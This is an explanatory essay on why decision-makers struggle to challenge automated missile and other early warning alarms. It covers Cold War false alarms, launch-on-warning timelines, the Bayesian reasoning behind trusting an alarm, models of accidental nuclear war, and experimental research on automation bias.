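# Why decision-makers find it hard to challenge automated early warning systems

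## What early warning systems do and who acts on their alarms

An early warning system consists of the sensors, rules and people that turn signs of a coming danger into an alarm for those who must act. Governments run such systems for missile attacks, invasions, storms, famines and epidemics. The military ones belong to a wider network that officers call C3I (command, control, communications and intelligence), through which a military learns of events and issues orders. Athans (1980), in *System Theoretic Challenges and Research Opportunities in Military C3 Systems*, described the network's job as getting relevant, accurate and timely information to commanders. Athans added that commanders have to make decisions knowing that their picture of events may be wrong or late. Athans also noted that faster weapons leave less time for human decisions and so push militaries towards automation.

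The American missile attack warning system is among the best documented, partly because a series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led two senators to investigate it. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divides the system into sensors, the computers and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and the command posts where officers judge what the data mean.

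### One missile warning, step by step

Satellites first detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor. The system automatically compares this radiation with the heat signatures of earlier launches to separate probable missiles from other sources of heat. Some minutes later, ground radars can track the missile itself. Radar relies on a different physical effect, so it provides a check on the satellites. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, American officers must have both kinds of evidence before they assess a warning as a viable threat. The US Space Operations Command directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that the warning satellites' output alone cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning.

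One reason is that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared radiation. Engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the system. With a given sensor, a setting that produces fewer misses (real dangers that raise no alarm) produces more false alarms (alarms with no real danger behind them). Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described the same trade-off in the decision to retaliate, where precautions against firing when there is no attack raise the chance of failing to fire during a real one.

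In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, drew up a timetable of how the half hour after a Russian launch would unfold. The table follows it.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plume and transmit the data to the warning centres | Yes |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | No |
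| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach | No |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | No |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, computers update the predicted targets, and crews confirm the attack | Partly |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | No |
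| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon war room transmits it, and launch crews authenticate it | No |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence | Yes |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | – |

An automatic detection becomes a human judgement when the crew reports its confidence. The BBC's *Sparring in space* describes the operations room near Denver, where one crew member shouts the country of launch and the others repeat it back before they track the missile towards its likely point of impact. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, assesses the threat. Its officer in charge contacts the sensor sites directly to check whether a launch is a valid threat, according to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Analysts also consider the international situation. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander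 reports high confidence once a second type of sensor has confirmed the launch, and may report low confidence until then. The president can therefore be on the phone before any radar has detected a missile.

Officers handle the alarm in a series of conference calls. Hart and Goldwater described three levels. A missile display conference brings together the duty officers of the main command posts. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference adds senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference adds the president. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

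Officers near the bottom of the chain of command routinely dismiss alarms. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea that people simply accept what the system reports. However, all of these warnings came when there was no nuclear war, and Chambers and colleagues warn that assessing a warning would be harder during a conventional conflict that had already damaged some of the sensors.

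The division of labour in the table still broadly holds. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present American systems semi-automated because machines detect and track while operators interpret. The automated part is growing. The US Space Force accepted new processing software for its warning satellites in 2025. An executive of the contractor, SciTec, says the software uses artificial intelligence and machine learning throughout (Oxford, 2025), though this is a vendor's description of its own product. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* considers automated retaliation unlikely in China, but it also reports optimism there that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones, which could weaken the practice of requiring two independent kinds of sensor.

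Estimates of how much of the half hour the president has to decide vary widely. Marsh estimates 14 to 21 minutes for an attack with land-based missiles and zero to three for missiles from a submarine about a thousand miles offshore. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Much of the difference comes from what each writer subtracts for other steps. Marsh allows three to six minutes for sending the order and firing the missiles, and about a minute for each conference. Blair allows ten minutes from the president's order to the last missile leaving its silo, and up to six to reach and brief the president. On Blair's figures, a president who insists on waiting for the radars has two to seven minutes left.

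### Launch on warning

These deadlines exist because of launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. Some writers call it launch under attack, while others, including Marsh, use that name for a separate, more cautious policy. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified American documents, says the option entered US war plans under the Carter and Reagan administrations. It says the technology came earlier, with radars that gave about fifteen minutes' notice in the early 1960s and satellites that made the option more practicable in the early 1970s.

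The reasoning starts from the vulnerability of missile silos, which cannot move and whose locations an attacker knows. To survive an accurate attack, a silo's missile has to launch before the warheads arrive. Detecting and assessing the attack takes up the first part of the half hour, and transmitting the order, authenticating it and firing take up the last part. Any further check reduces the time that remains. A launched missile cannot be called back if the warning proves false, whereas bomber crews can start their engines or even take off on a doubtful warning and return to base an hour later. An earlier version of *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former head of the CIA, as saying that the system "is not designed to debate the decision."

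Chambers and colleagues object to the idea that the process carries a president automatically towards a launch. They argue that successive American administrations have kept the option of launching before an attack lands, but have followed a policy of not relying on it. Submarines on patrol would survive a first strike and could retaliate later, so a president may always wait, and the process does not lead to an order to fire by default. This is a strong point, because the deadline depends on which weapons a state wants to save, and a government willing to absorb a first strike gives its leaders far longer to doubt the warning. But Chambers and colleagues also accept that a president who feared losing contact with the forces, or dying in the attack, might feel pressed to order a strike early. They advise against giving up the option because they think it helps to deter an attack. Marsh judged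 accidental nuclear war significantly more likely if the United States adopted launch on warning as she defined it.

### Lists of indicators

Other early warning systems work over weeks or months, without radar. Analysts list the developments they expect to see before the danger arrives, check each one regularly, and score how far it has moved from its normal state. They raise an alarm when enough of these developments have changed.

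Soviet intelligence ran Operation RYaN in the 1980s to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States or its allies. The research institute Chatham House describes how KGB officers in Britain had to report whether the government was asking for more blood, paying high prices for it or opening new donor centres. Activity around nuclear weapons sites and the places to which officials would evacuate also counted as a sign. Chambers and colleagues recount that American watch cells followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War, so that departures from the routine would stand out before anyone launched a missile. They add that this practice has since declined.

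An indicator system gives its users more time than a missile warning does, but its evidence is less direct. A satellite detects heat from the rocket itself, while an indicator system relies on signs such as a drive for blood donors, which may come before a war or follow a shortage in hospitals. Treating the drive as a warning requires an assumption about how an enemy would prepare, and no second instrument can confirm that assumption as a radar can confirm a launch.

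The two kinds of system also affect each other. Crews weigh a sensor alarm against the international situation, so months of worrying indicators can make a doubtful detection look more credible.

### Who decides, and what they can see

The people who act on alarms are, roughly, duty officers, senior commanders, civilian officials and political leaders. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers, who give advice and then have to carry out the order. But according to Blair, the advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

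Duty officers cannot order a launch. But Chatham House notes that they read the data first and can either pass an alarm upwards or calm the situation down, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning to be false.

The evidence available to each of these people varies a good deal. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analysed them and sent the other posts its results. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found later in the 1980s that the computers at NORAD and at other commands did not process data identically, so two posts could have different pictures of the same event. Leaders above the command posts do not see the raw data. Under Space Operations Command's directive, the president, the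 secretary of defense and the Canadian prime minister receive processed warning information and threat assessments. Chambers and colleagues write that in the most urgent cases the president would probably get these by voice or video call, without the visual aids that help leaders follow a hurricane. The person with the authority to act therefore hears a conclusion and has to ask other people about the evidence behind it.

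### Accepting, disputing and reframing

Someone who receives an alarm can accept it and act on it, perhaps after checking. Deference is narrower. It means acting on the system's verdict without forming one's own judgement. It differs from automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Deference need not be a personal failing, since a rule can require it. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the American bombers, had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent because the crews had only minutes to escape and starting the engines did not commit anyone to war.

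A second response is to dispute the reading, on the grounds that the sensor, the computer or the line is faulty and there is no real threat. On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the posts were receiving different figures. Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. The chip had been replacing zeros with the digit 2 in the fields for the number of attacking missiles, and NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. The officers could dispute the reading because they had other readings to compare it with.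 Hart and Goldwater still wondered whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

The third response is to accept that the instruments are working but argue that the event is not the kind the alarm indicates. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its troop training. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the projected area in which a missile could come down, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missiles were real; the officers needed to establish why they had been launched. American procedure leaves some room for this, since test launches are common and the projected point of impact, usually in the ocean, tends to show whether a launch is a threat. Marsh notes that the conference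 proceeds as if the threat were unknown even when intelligence has reported a test beforehand. An innocent explanation that the procedure does not cover has to come from someone who knows something the sensors do not measure and can get others to listen in the minutes available.

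## When it is rational to follow the alarm

An officer who accepts an alarm without argument may be right to do so. Probability and decision theory provide a standard for judging this, which compares how probable the danger is once the alarm has sounded with how probable it must be before the proposed response is worth its risks. If the required probability is low enough, it can be sensible to act on an alarm that is almost certainly false.

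### What one alarm does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none. In this form the rule reads:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (probability of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ probability of an alarm if there is none)

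Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the alarm is during an attack than otherwise. The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded.

In a hypothetical case, the probability of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Multiplying odds of about one in a million by 990 gives a probability of about 0.1%. Over a million such days, the system would raise about a thousand false alarms and about one true one. The officer should therefore think an alarm is very probably false, even though the system detects nearly every attack and rarely raises false alarms.

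Suppose the same alarm sounds during a crisis so severe that the probability of an attack that day is already 1 in 100. The alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. An officer would therefore be wrong to dismiss it, even though the sensor is no better than it was in peacetime, when doubting it was right.

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends heavily on the base rate, which no sensor supplies. If the chance of an attack that day, given the crisis, was 1 in 10,000, the same alarm would raise it to only 9%. Two officers who agree completely about the equipment can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the alarm is real.

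American procedure during the Cold War included a rough version of this calculation. According to Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. The paper likens the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian base rate. Combining it with sensor data is correct in principle, but Blair worried that a tense period and a single false alarm could together convince NORAD of an attack. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

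### Two sensors and a shared fault

A second sensor is the natural remedy for a doubtful alarm. Suppose the invented system has a satellite and a radar with the same error rates, and both raise the alarm. If they are independent, so that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. The product is about 980,000, which raises the peacetime probability to about 50%.

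But suppose half of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that sets off both. A double false alarm then happens on about 1 quiet day in 2,000, rather than the 1 in a million expected if the sensors were independent. The likelihood ratio for the pair falls to about 2,000, and the probability of an attack is about 0.2%.

| Evidence | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
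| One alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 50% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, half of all false alarms shared | 0.2% | 95% |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Adding sensors does not help if they share the fault. Ten of them would still sound together on 1 quiet day in 2,000, and their unanimous alarm in peacetime could not raise the probability of a real threat above about 0.2%. Even an uncommon shared fault accounts for most joint false alarms, because independent ones almost never coincide. If only one false alarm in a hundred had a shared cause, two alarms in peacetime would put the probability of a real threat at about 8%.

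*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes how a 1975 fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama disabled a large number of redundant safety systems. Borning concludes that people should be sceptical of very low failure probabilities that engineers calculate by assuming their systems fail independently. Redundancy can also introduce faults. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running identical software, and a correction to that software left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step. The fault delayed the launch.

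Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but their data may reach officers through the same computers and displays. In *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT point out that a fault in those electronics can look like a detection confirmed by redundant sensors. In 1979, a training tape left running at NORAD simulated the data that would have confirmed a launch. An officer therefore has to ask whether the two signals pass through the same electronics, as well as whether the sensors differ.

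Borning applies a similar criticism to a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. Garwin wanted a system that could launch about fifty missiles on the evidence of redundant infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. The missiles would stay unarmed until a further command. He calculated that random signals that matched the firing code by chance would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts this arithmetic but calls it misleading, since it leaves out everything else that could go wrong. Several satellites of one type could all respond to the same misleading source of heat. A likelihood ratio also covers only the causes that designers have thought of, and in 1960 they had not thought of a radar echo from the rising moon.

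A crisis can itself be a shared cause, because it affects how people read every report. Borning recounts that during the Suez crisis of 1956, four alarming reports of Soviet and other military activity came in on a single night. All were mistaken or had innocent explanations, but together they seemed to form a pattern.

### How probable is probable enough

Once there is a probability, what to do about it depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the loss from ignoring a true one, each compared with having done the right thing. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, since it does harm only if the alarm is false. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

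p > F / (F + M)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If ignoring a true alarm is nine times as costly, it is 10%.

This rule supports the old standing order to alert American bomber crews on any indication of attack, because F was small and M was the loss of the bombers. If M was ten thousand times F, the threshold was about 0.01%. The invented peacetime alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real, which is well above that threshold, so the officer who gave the order did not have to believe the alarm. But F may have been larger than the cost of fuel. Borning notes that about a hundred B-52 crews responded to the false alarm of 3 June 1980, and that Soviet observers might have seen the preparations and raised their own alert. Pentagon officials reported no such reaction, but they could not assure journalists that there would be none after another false alarm.

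For a missile launch, F is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, sets out four possible outcomes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). If the warning is false and the president holds fire, the result is a close call. If it is real and the president responds, the system has worked as intended. Winnefeld considers it a disaster if the president is unsure and leaves a real attack unanswered, or responds to a false warning with missiles that cannot be recalled.

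His scheme does not specify how much worse one disaster is than the other, which depends on what an immediate launch would save. Montoya and Kemp observe that launching immediately would not reduce the number of warheads landing on the United States, so those deaths do not belong in M. M should instead include the loss of the ability to retaliate and of any deterrence that depends on it. If a country keeps all its weapons where an enemy can destroy them, M is very large and the threshold falls. Its leaders could then have reason to launch on evidence that leaders with safer weapons should reject.

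Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, running each scenario 10,000 times, to estimate how many missiles would be lost. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. They assumed that no Russian missile would malfunction and that no explosion would disrupt another incoming warhead, so the real losses would probably be smaller. By their count, American planners would need about 300 of the 400 missiles to target Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out attack, the Russian forces would already have fired their weapons, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets about as well as before. American submarines would still carry about 1,000 warheads.

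These figures cover the weapons, but retaliation also requires someone who is alive and able to give the order. Borning cites 1980s testimony in which Blair said that American forces were in practice geared for launch on warning because they had little confidence in their ability to absorb an attack first. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, was still calling for a command system robust enough to make retaliation after an attack dependable. McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, is more confident, citing a redundant communications network on the ground, in the air and in space. This disagreement matters more to M than the number of surviving silos does, because intact missiles are of little use if the command system would fail within the hour.

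McDonnell also criticises the American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which recommended keeping some forces ready for prompt launch to deter a surprise attack. He argues that the review asserted the risk of surprise attack without comparing it with the risk of a mistaken launch. In terms of the threshold, it gave a reason to think M is large but did not estimate F.

### The value of waiting

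The threshold compares acting now with not acting at all. A leader may also be able to wait until the truth is clear and then decide. Waiting causes a loss only if the attack is real, so its expected loss is p × W, where W is the loss the delay would cause. Launching at once is better than waiting only when p exceeds F / (F + W). Suppose F and M are equal, so that the original threshold is 50%. If surviving forces reduce W to a hundredth of F, the threshold rises to 99%. Neither the two independent peacetime alarms nor the single crisis alarm would then justify an immediate launch.

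*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a policy based on Winnefeld's idea of "decide under attack". When a warning arrives, the president could order a retaliation that begins after a delay, which Winnefeld puts at a few hours. If no warheads land, the president cancels the order. If warheads do land and the president dies or loses contact with the forces, the surviving forces carry out the order.

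The delayed order lowers both losses. F falls because the president can withdraw the order before any weapon leaves, and M falls because retaliation no longer depends on the president surviving. This partly answers the worry about command, since the forces would have their instructions before the attack arrived. An enemy would also gain less from using a cyberattack to make a president hesitate. Winnefeld would keep immediate launch available for cases where the president is certain. Falcone and colleagues want the delayed response to replace immediate launch as the basis of American policy, while Montoya and Kemp would wait for confirmed detonations before deciding anything.

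A standing order creates a new danger, since a false alarm could lead to war if nobody managed to cancel the order. Winnefeld argues that this would require a false warning and a presidential order to coincide with either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the incapacity of the president with no successor available. He considers the odds minuscule. That is fair if these events are separate accidents, but an attacker could cause several of them at once. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a convincing signal across several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that no warheads would have landed, so other channels would still be working and there would be hours to use them. This holds as long as the attacker has not disrupted those channels too.

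### When a human check adds information

Having time to wait is useful only if someone can learn something during it. A check adds information if, given what the machine has already reported, its possible results have different probabilities in a real attack than in a false alarm. Otherwise its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that the attack is real don't change.

Falcone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sergeant in 2028. He used to compare each warning with the sensor's settings and raw output, but new software, partly built on machine learning, has made the raw data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to report. If he can see only the verdict, he will pass on true and false alarms alike, so his signature adds a step to the procedure but no evidence that the alarm is true. Agreement among senior officers in a conference adds no evidence either if they have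 all read the same display, however many of them agree. An officer who dismisses every alarm on principle also adds no evidence, although in peacetime he would nearly always be right.

In June 1980 the officers had information beyond the alarm itself, because they reviewed the raw data from the sensors, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The failed chip lay between the sensors and the displays, so the raw data could show whether an attack was real.

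Checking an alarm affects the decision most when tension is high and the officer has most reason to believe the alarm. Suppose, in the invented example, that the officer telephones a radar site whose records would confirm 99% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. In peacetime, a call that confirms the alarm raises the probability of attack from 0.1% to about 1%, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind about launching. In the crisis, it raises the probability from 91% to 99%, and a call that does not confirm the alarm lowers it from 91% to about 10%.

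Militaries may nevertheless check alarms less in a crisis. Borning thought that any launch-on-warning policy would almost certainly operate only then, and objected that this would activate a questionable system when the most caution was needed. A Bayesian could reply that a lower standard of confirmation need not be careless, because in the invented example an attack is more probable after one alarm in the crisis (91%) than after two independent alarms in peacetime (about 50%). But this holds only if the crisis has raised the probability of attack as much as the example assumes, and if false alarms do not become more common when forces are on alert. Borning notes that nobody has been able to test the two sides' warning systems while both are on high alert.

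A person with no separate evidence may do best to rely on the system. But they should use the system's record to judge how likely an alarm is to be real, and that probability may be far lower than the word "attack" on a screen suggests. Outsiders cannot work out this probability for NORAD today because, according to Barrett and colleagues, it has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

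### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have used the older figures to estimate how often false alarms might lead to war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from first warning to launch and applied the model to NORAD's data. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

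The implied chance of nuclear war in any ordinary period is much less than 50%. Wallace and colleagues assumed a crisis and did not estimate how often one would occur. If one such crisis occurred every fifty years, there would be a dangerous false alarm in about 1% of years, and war would still require a leader to decide to launch.

The result depends strongly on the time available. Barrett and colleagues, who built on this work, assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes, the probability that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). They take 3.5 minutes as the most likely average. For an American president under launch on warning, their most likely figure for w is about 20 minutes against land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes against submarine missiles. With these figures,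 about 0.3% of false alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline in the land-based case and 40% in the submarine case.

Their full model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce an accident. For each kind of false alarm, they multiply its yearly rate by the probability that every safeguard against it fails, and add up the results. They take the alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. Their most likely value for the probability of a crisis is 2% a year, or one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times.

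The median estimate was a 0.9% chance per year that either side would launch in response to a false alarm, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods lowered the median to 0.3%. Assuming instead that both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide, also lowered it to 0.3%.

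The range is more informative than the median, and Barrett and colleagues recommend focusing on it. They treat the Soviet and Russian systems as equivalent to the American one, and assume that false alarms arrive at random and that most of the inputs are uncorrelated. A common-cause failure would violate the last assumption. The absence of an accidental nuclear war does little to narrow the range. By their calculation, 37 years without one rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%, with 95% confidence.

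Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later widened the approach to 14 scenarios, including false alarms, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests that such methods could also reveal paths to nuclear war that people might otherwise overlook, though he warns that they are difficult to transfer from engineering to deterrence.

Historical accounts can look more reassuring. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental war. Borning likewise thought the United States had been nowhere near launching in 1979 and 1980, because officers had time to notice the errors and procedures called for independent confirmation. But he expected officers to be less ready to blame a computer at a time of great tension. Podvig (2025), in *False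 alarms and incidents*, also thinks false alarms could be much more dangerous in a crisis. These views are compatible with the models, in which each alarm has a small chance of leading to disaster and about half of the estimated risk comes from rare crises.

The models are least informative about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader had explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false warning. This was after the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and he did not order one. From this case they derived a range of probabilities for a nuclear launch in calm periods, with an average of one in three. They had no case from a crisis, so for crises they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely.

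## Automation bias: why people stop checking

Automation bias means relying on a warning system more than its record justifies, usually by skipping a check that would have exposed an error. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues studied the problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their definition of it as the "tendency to use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In this case, an officer treats the alert as if it were the result of a search that nobody has made.

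The definition covers two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction, as a warning crew would if it reported a false attack as real without looking at evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as the crew would if it overlooked signs of a real attack. Accepting a false alarm is not automation bias if the crew has nothing to check the alarm against. In that case, the fault lies with whoever designed the system.

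Complacency is a related problem that begins before anything has gone wrong, when people watch a system less closely because it usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The paper adds that doctors reportedly defer most readily when a machine classes a case as normal. If warning crews behave the same way, they may question a screen that shows no alarm less than they question an alarm.

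### The first experiments

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map never were.

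The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

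The students without the aid noticed nearly all of the unannounced events, so the events were not hard to see, but those with the aid missed about two in five. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although they knew which source to believe. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

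Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) that people without an aid outperformed those with one. The NASA figures support this only for the events that the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better. In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt likewise found in *Automation bias* (2011) that most research shows better overall performance with decision aids, although people often fail to recognise the new errors that the aids introduce. An overall score weights every event equally, so it is a poor guide to missile warning, where one error of commission could outweigh years of correct responses.

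In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those working alone. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction made no difference, but teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission. The co-pilots in the pairs also had to solve multiplication problems, so watching the screen was not their only task. But missile crews have other duties too, and two people who rely on the same aid can fail together.

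### Why checking stops

People may follow a wrong alert because they discount the other evidence or because they never look at it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people both the alert and the conflicting evidence. She asked 70 students to imagine a damaged aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar study with 69 students, about a car's warning computer, also found no average preference for the computer.

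This suggests that the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges, but that is not the whole explanation. Some of the 70 students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, and choosing on paper is easier than monitoring a live display. Later experiments found that people sometimes discount contradictory readings, and sometimes look at them without taking them in.

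Experiments with prescribing software have measured more directly how much people check. Fewer people opened the relevant drug references when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software. The less time people spent on the references, the more often they followed wrong alerts and missed prescribing errors that triggered no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error, but also that participants made far fewer errors with correct alerts than without the software.

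People may stop checking partly because they feel the aid has taken over the job. In the flight simulator, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the students answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

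People may also stop checking because they move their attention to other work. An operator with too much to do might reasonably stop watching a gauge that a computer is also monitoring, but the evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it and reported just as much effort, so there is little sign that the attention they saved helped them elsewhere. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), also found automation bias when people had only one task, typically one involving a diagnosis that was hard to verify. A missile warning is more like these cases than like a gauge in a red zone, because the crew has to work out what caused the detection.

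Time pressure makes a difficult check harder. Goddard and colleagues list time constraints, workload and task complexity among the conditions that strain people's mental resources and affect automation bias. But neither complexity nor interruptions changed the error rates in the prescribing experiment. Skipping a check to meet a deadline can be sensible. It is a bias only if the person had time for the check and the result could have changed the decision.

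Loss of skill develops more slowly than the other causes of automation bias. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes how people's skills weaken when they over-rely on automation, leaving them unprepared to take back control. An officer who has spent years reading the software's assessments might struggle to interpret raw infrared data when a rare alarm requires it. Unlike with the other causes, the officer may want to check the alarm but no longer know how. Experiments lasting about an hour cannot show how large this effect is.

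An alert can also change how people read the evidence they do examine. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. In a study published by Mosier, Skitka and Heers in 1998, airline pilots flew simulated flights that included automation failures. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is especially dangerous in a team, because an officer who honestly reports a confirming sign that never appeared gives colleagues what sounds like independent evidence.

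In the same study, pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect.

### Why a reliable system leaves more errors uncaught

A more accurate aid may make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a finding from Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely turns up an error when the aid is good. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks all 100 outputs will find an error only once.

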